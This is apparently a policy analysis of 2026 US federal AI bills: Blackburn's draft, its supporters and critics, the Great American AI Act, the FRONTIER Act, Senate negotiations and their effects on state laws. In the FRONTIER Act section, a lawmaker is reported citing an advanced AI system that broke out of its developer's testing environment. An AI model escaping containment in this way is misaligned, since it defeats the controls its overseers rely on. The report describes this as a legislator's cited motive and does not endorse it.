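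The case for national rules is much stronger for AI development than for AI use. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules can affect what people in Ohio get, whereas a notice to a rejected tenant in Denver doesn't affect people in other states. But even for development, this argument supports a single federal standard, and the administration did not propose a safety standard to replace SB 53.

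### Blackburn, Trump and Cruz

Blackburn had worked with the White House on the draft, and a source told Axios that she expected further negotiations. She evidently lacked the administration's endorsement. When The Daily Signal asked whether the White House supported her proposal, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators" (Mitchell, 2026, *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*).

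PYMNTS, a business news site, observed that Senator Marsha Blackburn was "at pains to avoid openly clashing with the administration". In April she presented her draft as a way to carry out the White House framework. Her office's press release lists "six key objectives" in the framework, which match its first six sections. The list omits the seventh section, on preempting state laws, although she still promised "one rulebook".

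She also needed the support of Ted Cruz, whose moratorium she had helped defeat. He chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the draft's subject matter, and a chair can stall a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. Her office sent him the draft before its release, but Axios could not establish his position. The framework was closer to his views than her draft was. It included "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test AI products under relaxed rules. Cruz had introduced a bill in September 2025 to create them, and Blackburn's draft has none.

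Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee. A bill that carried Trump's name and protected Nashville's musicians could help her in the Republican primary, though she had supported its main parts long before the campaign. If she won, she would have less than a year to pass it before leaving the Senate in January 2027.

#### Could a package win more votes?

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so the bill would need at least seven votes from outside the party to end debate. The moratorium had offered Democrats nothing in return for giving up state laws. Blackburn's bill would leave most state laws in place, and it offered Democrats federal rules that senators from their party had helped write. The Democratic sponsors of its provisions included Richard Blumenthal (the Kids Online Safety Act, the GUARD Act and the testing program), Dick Durbin (the liability title and the repeal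 of Section 230) and Chris Coons of Delaware (the NO FAKES Act).

The package could work as a trade, but Blackburn offered little to the people who most wanted preemption. A company that supported the moratorium to avoid SB 53 would still have to obey SB 53, and could also face federal testing and lawsuits. The package also draws opposition from people who object to only one part of it. A Democrat who likes the child-safety rules may dislike the audits for bias against conservatives, and a Republican who likes both may side with Trump on copyright.

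ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) makes a related objection. The think tank supports many parts of the Kids Online Safety Act, including some of the parental controls, but argues that it is "not an AI bill" and that packaging it with unrelated proposals makes serious debate harder. Title IV mainly regulates social networks and games, which supports the first point. The second is less certain because the Senate passed the act in a package in 2024, although the other bill in that package also concerned children online.

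### Who supported the draft

On 22 April Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced "growing momentum" and named 22 organizations and a former FBI agent as supporters. Ten of the organizations represent writers, musicians, publishers, film studios or other copyright owners.

Some of their statements were weaker than endorsements. The Motion Picture Association wrote that it "appreciates" Blackburn's commitment to creators and innovation but did not mention the draft. Encode AI, an AI policy group, praised her for taking national security seriously. The Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions on testing, accountability and jobs "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation".

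The Authors Guild argued that the bill would give creators and AI companies legal certainty. Title XV would do so because judges would no longer have to weigh the four fair use factors in each case, but developers would always lose on fair use. The Recording Industry Association of America overstated the case law when it wrote that courts had "made clear" that AI training requires a license. Two federal judges in California had ruled for developers on training in 2025, and no appeals court had decided the question by April 2026.

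Groups worried about AI safety mostly praised the testing program. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network argued that companies may be on a path to superintelligence and that the Department of Energy needs to test their most advanced systems for strategic risks. Title VI would provide those tests, though it would not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made the economic argument that rules would build public trust, which would make people more willing to adopt AI.

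Maurine Molak, a co-founder of ParentsSOS whose son David died at 16, welcomed the combination of the Kids Online Safety Act with rules for chatbots. Blackburn also put children first in her case for the bill. In her column *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she described joining bereaved parents at a rally outside the Capitol and cited recent social media verdicts in California and New Mexico as a sign of momentum. Those verdicts complicate the case for a new federal law, because the plaintiffs won them under existing law.

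Conservative supporters disagreed about what the draft does to state laws, although the press release does not mention the disagreement. Mike Davis, who coined the "4 Cs" according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, still presented the bill as ending the patchwork of state laws, as he had in December. It would not, because the draft leaves most state laws alone. The Alliance for a Better Future described the draft much more accurately when it praised Blackburn for handling preemption "with care and thoughtfulness".

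### Who opposed it

#### Too much regulation

Many of the critics also wanted a national AI law. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026) strongly supported a single national standard but rejected the draft as "at odds with President Trump's AI policy". The White House framework, published the next day, largely confirmed that conflict.

Omaar (2026), in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, called the draft "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech". Omaar works at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, and wanted Congress to keep permitting new technology by default and regulating specific problems. The complaint about old grievances is partly fair, because the repeal of Section 230 and the rules on social media feeds were not written for AI. Omaar also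 criticized regimes that "treat every actor and every use case the same way". That criticism applies to Title VII, which has no exemption for small developers, but not to Title VI, which covers only systems above a very high computing threshold. Omaar urged Congress to return to its bipartisan proposals, but Blackburn took much of her draft from bipartisan bills.

#### The Foundation for American Innovation's critique

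The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the fullest criticism of the draft, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), on 9 April. It liked the provisions that would write the federal AI testing center at NIST into law and make foreign developers appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers. It considered the rest of the draft a threat to American leadership in AI.

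The foundation's best new evidence concerns security. It lists 159 successful intrusions into the Department of Energy's systems between 2010 and 2014, a Russian breach in 2020, and a breach in July 2025 at a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. This record weakens the argument that supporters of Title VI can make from the department's experience of guarding nuclear secrets. It strengthens the case for testing models on the developers' own computers, but it is not a reason to abandon compulsory testing. The foundation was also right that the draft sets up a second testing program alongside NIST's without funding it.

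Some of its other objections are weaker:

- It wrote that the draft directs the department "to study the nationalization of AI labs". The text mentions nationalization only as one option that the department might propose.
- It used the White House's principle against government pressure over content to argue against handing over model weights. A company that hands over its weights does not have to change what its model says. The principle is a better argument against the political bias audits in Title VIII.
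- It objected that a federal right to sue over defective AI departs from legal tradition, and cited a 1938 Supreme Court case, *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*. It is true that state law governs most injury claims. But *Erie* limits what federal judges may invent, not what Congress may enact, and Congress gave injured railroad workers a federal right to sue in 1908.

The foundation's claim that the draft would be "existential" for American AI leadership depends mostly on Title XV. If developers needed permission to train on copyrighted works, they would have to license enormous collections of text, while foreign competitors might not. The other titles would cost the largest companies money, but the foundation gave no estimate that would justify the word "existential."

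#### Surveillance and federal control

The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* attacked both proposals from the right, relaying fears of "identity-gated access, continuous monitoring, traceable content, and federally managed AI development". The fear of identity-gated access is close to the truth for chatbots, since everyone would need an account and proof of age. The digital rights group EFF had made a similar objection to the standalone GUARD Act.

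The other fears overstate what the draft would do. The Department of Energy would have to outline proposals for monitoring AI chips and cloud computing, but no monitoring could begin until Congress passed another law. Users could choose whether to mark the origin of their AI-generated content. The government would test the most powerful models but would not manage their development.

### The GUARDRAILS Act

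Democrats who wanted to protect state laws focused on Trump's executive order. On 20 March, the day the framework came out, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to cancel the order. AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act of 2026* (2026) lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a Senate version with five other Democrats on 26 March.

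The U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) would give the December order "no force or effect" and bar agencies from spending federal money to carry it out. That would end the task force, the list of onerous state laws and the threat to states' broadband money. But the bill would not stop Congress from preempting state laws later, and it might not stop the Justice Department from suing states, because the department could sue without the order. Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

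*Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Representative Beyer's office, described the order as an attempt to impose a moratorium on state AI policies. This exaggerates the order's legal effect, since states can still pass and enforce AI laws, but the funding threat might deter some from doing so. Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees broadband, called that threat "illegal coercion". In his office's announcement, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut accused Trump of caring only about the profits of his "billionaire buddies in the AI industry".

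Some of the sponsors were open to a national law. Beyer wanted states to keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI". Blackburn made a similar argument when she abandoned the moratorium deal in 2025. Ted Lieu of California wanted Congress, rather than an executive order, to set national AI policy.

A senator could consistently support both the GUARDRAILS Act and Blackburn's draft, because the draft does not use the task force or the funding conditions. Two of the Democrats behind the Senate version of the GUARDRAILS Act were Coons, Blackburn's partner on the NO FAKES Act, and Murphy, an original sponsor of the GUARD Act. But to win their votes for the whole package, she would have to persuade them to support a bill she promoted as codifying the order they wanted to repeal.

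## June to December 2026: rival bills and the fate of the draft

By the summer of 2026, other bills had overtaken Blackburn's draft. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in June, lists four of the bills she built her draft from: the NO FAKES, TRAIN, GUARD and AI LEAD Acts. They appear in its sections on consumer protection and AI developers, neither of which lists the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act itself. The tracker is selective, so the omission does not prove that she never formally introduced the act. But reporters saw better prospects in other bills. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called a House draft "the best chance yet for significant federal action". In September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, saw the best chance in a bill that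 three other senators were negotiating.

### Blackburn's election as governor

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on 3 November with 45.5% of the vote, against 43% for the Democrat Jerri Green, according to *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026). She takes office in January. If she resigns from the Senate before then, the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint her successor; otherwise she can make the appointment herself. The appointee will hold the seat until the November 2028 election.

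The political scientist John Geer told Skinner that Blackburn would probably look for someone loyal who shares her views. That person might take up her AI bill, but would be one of the Senate's most junior members, without her years of work on the component bills. Blackburn will sign or veto Tennessee's AI laws, most of which her draft would have left in force.

The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it and start over in committee. This applies to all the separate bills in Blackburn's package, and to the package itself if she introduced it. A discussion draft has no formal status and does not lapse, so any senator could introduce her text in the new Congress.

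The package is also losing Dick Durbin, who did not run for re-election. He wrote the liability bill with Josh Hawley and backed Lindsey Graham's bill to repeal Section 230. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal remain in the Senate, so the GUARD Act and the federal testing program keep their main sponsors.

### Bills that moved without the package

Some of Blackburn's component bills made progress separately. In the table, "introduced" describes a bill's status in June 2026.

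| Bill | Title in the March draft | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | IV | The House passed its own version, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026, without the duty of care |
| GUARD Act | V | The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | VI | Introduced; no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| AI LEAD Act | VII | Introduced in the Senate |
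| NO FAKES Act | XII | Introduced in both chambers |
| TRAIN Act | XIII | Introduced in both chambers |

The two bills that moved furthest both aim to protect children. The KIDS Act also contains chatbot rules from another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act. These rules are much milder than the GUARD Act's and would require companies to tell minors that a chatbot is an AI system and not a licensed professional.

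Ted Cruz introduced another alternative, the CHATBOT Act. According to Steptoe, it would require family accounts for children who use chatbots and verifiable parental consent for teenagers. That approach is closer to the White House framework than to Blackburn's Title V, which would ban AI companions for minors outright.

The think tank ITIF had argued that Congress should handle AI and children's safety separately, and these results partly support that view. The DEFIANCE Act, a narrow bill that was never in Blackburn's package, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026. It would let people sue over sexually explicit digital forgeries of themselves. But most of the bills in the tracker are narrow, and most had gone no further than introduction by June. Only one had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent.

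Liability was especially difficult because Republicans disagreed about whether to expand or limit it. Hawley wanted a federal right to sue AI developers, while Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had introduced a bill to give some of them immunity if they met certain conditions.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan wrote that news of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to support it.

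The draft covers many subjects, including research, cybersecurity and jobs, but its main rules are for the most powerful models. Jay Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the following duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue:

- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- hire a licensed outside auditor, who checks both whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate;
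- report critical safety incidents to the federal AI testing center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The revenue threshold and both deadlines match California's SB 53. The requirement for outside auditors is a major addition, since SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety thresholds. Violations of the reporting and framework rules could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the testing center from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

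The draft also takes a simpler approach to AI layoffs than Blackburn's bill. Employers already have to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. The draft would require that notice to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the percentage of job losses due to it. Employers could still argue about the percentage, but they would not have to file quarterly reports.

#### What it would preempt

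Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect general laws, common-law claims, or state rules on what happens after a developer releases a model.

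The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that Section 121 is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025. The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating how landlords and employers use AI, which Section 121 would still allow.

The line between developing and releasing a model is unclear. If California required developers to test models for their ability to help make biological weapons, Section 121 would override that rule, because the draft defines development to include evaluating a model before release. If California instead prohibited anyone from offering an untested model to Californians, it could argue that the ban survives, because the draft preserves state laws on the "offering" of AI products. A developer would answer that the only way to obey the ban is to test the model before release. California would have a good reply, because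 the exception for laws on offering begins with "Nothing in this section preempts".

The same problem affects SB 53. Its rules on safety frameworks mostly concern development, but it also requires a report when a company releases a new model, and some of the incidents it covers happen after release. California could try to keep enforcing those parts. Trahan's office evidently expected a clearer result. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the office considered the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized".

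#### Objections

The Washington Examiner reported that groups representing the AI industry, civil society and workers all opposed the draft. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

One weakness of the draft is that Section 121 would override state laws that its federal rules don't replace. Trahan's office also expected it to override California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary of the draft from Jay Obernolte's office includes no equivalent federal duty. Developers would publish reports on a model's uses, limits and risks, and a pilot program would produce a template for describing models and their data. Californians could therefore lose information about training data for three years, with only the template to replace it.

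The draft's treatment of auditors is also hard to defend. If a licensed auditor carelessly approved a model that then helped someone cause a disaster, the victims could not sue the auditor for carelessness. They could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Under the draft, an auditor who followed the official rules has not committed willful misconduct. The main penalty for careless work is therefore the loss of a license. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would audit these companies without such protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt an auditing firm. Limiting the damages would have addressed that fear and still given auditors a financial reason to be careful.

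The three-year limit would give Congress a reason to revisit the subject, but the audit rules would expire along with the preemption. Companies would have to build a compliance program without knowing whether it would be useful in the fourth year.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It contains only the rules for the most powerful models. In explaining her support, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

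The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Blackburn's draft. Unlike her draft, it expressly counts fine-tuning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and hire someone each year to audit compliance with it |
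| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed organization assess whether the framework is good enough |

Counting spending is sensible. A laboratory that had raised $4 billion from investors but sold very little might escape SB 53's strictest rules, which start at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would cover it once its revenue passed $50 million. The test for a good framework is more questionable because safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that most people would find alarming.

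#### A power to stop a model

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency power that Blackburn's testing program lacks. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it if the danger continued. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

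These orders could also cover training and internal use, where Title VI of Blackburn's draft would allow only recommendations. An order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the dangerous model's output, so a company could not avoid it through distillation.

In return, developers would be assured that no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Courts could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, though developers generally could not challenge an order before it was final.

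The Commerce Department could raise the bill's 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the department could not extend the rules to those models without a new law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that had supported Blackburn's draft, gave its view in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

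#### What it would preempt

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage it, and reports of safety incidents. The ban is narrower than Section 121 of the earlier draft, but it has no end date.

The word "new" could cause a dispute over SB 53. California could argue that its law is not new because it took effect in January 2026. Developers would reply that Section 9 also stops states from enforcing such laws, which suggests that it covers existing ones. They would add that the sponsors promised a uniform national standard. The developers' reading fits the bill's purpose better, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

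Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is clearer about general laws than Blackburn's Section 1701. Blackburn's draft leaves room to argue that a statute written only for AI is still generally applicable. Section 9 protects "generally applicable" laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers", which mostly removes that argument for laws aimed at developers.

### The same state laws under three bills

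| State law | Blackburn's March draft | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Stands | Mostly falls, for three years | Probably falls, with no end date |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Stands | Falls for three years, according to Trahan's office | Probably stands, because it is not about catastrophic risk |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Stands | Stands, because it concerns use | Stands |
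| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Stands | Stands, because it concerns distribution and use | Stands |
| A state law on chatbots for minors | Stands if it is at least as protective as Title V | Stands unless it regulates how companies train the model | Stands |
| A future state law against AI voice clones in songs | Falls on the narrow reading of Section 1701 | Stands | Stands |
| An ordinary negligence suit against a developer | Stands | Stands | Stands |

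Blackburn's draft would override most new state laws on digital replicas but keep SB 53, while the rival House bills would override much or all of SB 53 and keep the replica laws. Obernolte and Trahan had in effect revived Section 4 of Blackburn's December outline, which would have replaced state safety rules for frontier developers with federal ones. Blackburn had dropped that section in March.

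None of the three bills would give a company a single set of rules for everything. Under all three, a landlord who uses software to screen tenants in Colorado and California would have to follow both states' rules. OpenAI would benefit much more from the House bills, because the state laws that burden it most are those on frontier models.

The House bills would also affect the safety rules that Governor Newsom's administration recommended in November differently. The FRONTIER Act would block compulsory outside testing, because outside evaluation is one of its three areas. California could probably adopt mandatory standards and shutdown orders, which are outside those areas, unless a court found that a state shutdown power obstructed the federal one. The Great American AI Act would block safety standards for training but would let California shut down a model after its release.

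### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, negotiated over another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on its terms, which came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

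These terms show how far some Republicans had moved. In June 2025 Cruz wanted states to stop regulating AI, with no federal safety rules to replace theirs. By September 2026 he was negotiating over a federal power to stop a product launch, which even Blackburn's draft did not include.

The main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had already canceled a committee vote planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

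That left very little time for a bill without a published text to clear committee, pass both chambers and be signed by the president before 3 January. Klobuchar was then elected governor of Minnesota, so the talks will lose their leading Democrat even if they continue next year. The lame-duck session offers one shortcut, the annual defense bill, which supporters of preemption tried to use in 2025. But Democrats who could not agree with Cruz in committee would have little reason to accept his terms in the defense bill.

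Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that doing so might take time. By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Blackburn had covered the same subject in Title XI, one of the least controversial parts of her draft.

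### The executive order and the states

With Congress stalled, Trump's executive order of December 2025 remained the administration's main tool against state AI laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act, the one law Trump had named, after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act.

The order's supporters can count this as a success, but it is hard to know how much the order contributed. A private company started the lawsuit, and Colorado's governor had wanted changes to the act since 2024. The replacement still regulates automated decisions.

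Illinois, meanwhile, passed a safety bill for frontier models shortly before the Great American AI Act came out, according to FPF.

California's SB 53 also shaped the federal bills that would replace it. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds for casualties and property damage. This is good evidence that states can serve as a testing ground for Congress. It also weakens the companies' complaint about conflicting rules, at least for frontier safety, where the states and the House sponsors have largely copied the same model.

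### A voluntary accord and a proposed ban

On 29 September, the day the Senate standstill was reported, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments with AI companies. On 3 December the White House set dates for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

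The accord's commitment to outside audits resembles the FRONTIER Act's audit rules, but a company that ignored it would break a promise to the president rather than federal law. That might still be costly for a company that wants federal contracts. The timetable is also awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

The accord does not preempt state law, because a voluntary agreement between the president and private companies cannot displace a statute. OpenAI still has to publish its safety framework and report incidents under SB 53. But the accord could affect the debate in Congress. Opponents of regulation can now say that the largest companies have already accepted outside audits, and supporters can reply that companies willing to hire auditors should have little objection to a law requiring audits.

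In September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, a provision that Reason attacked in November in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Blackburn's Title VI, by contrast, would only require the Department of Energy to study superintelligence and propose ways to manage it.

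The Sanders-Casar bill will also lapse in January if Congress does not pass it. Casar has chosen a narrower priority for the next Congress, a ban on AI systems that build better AI.
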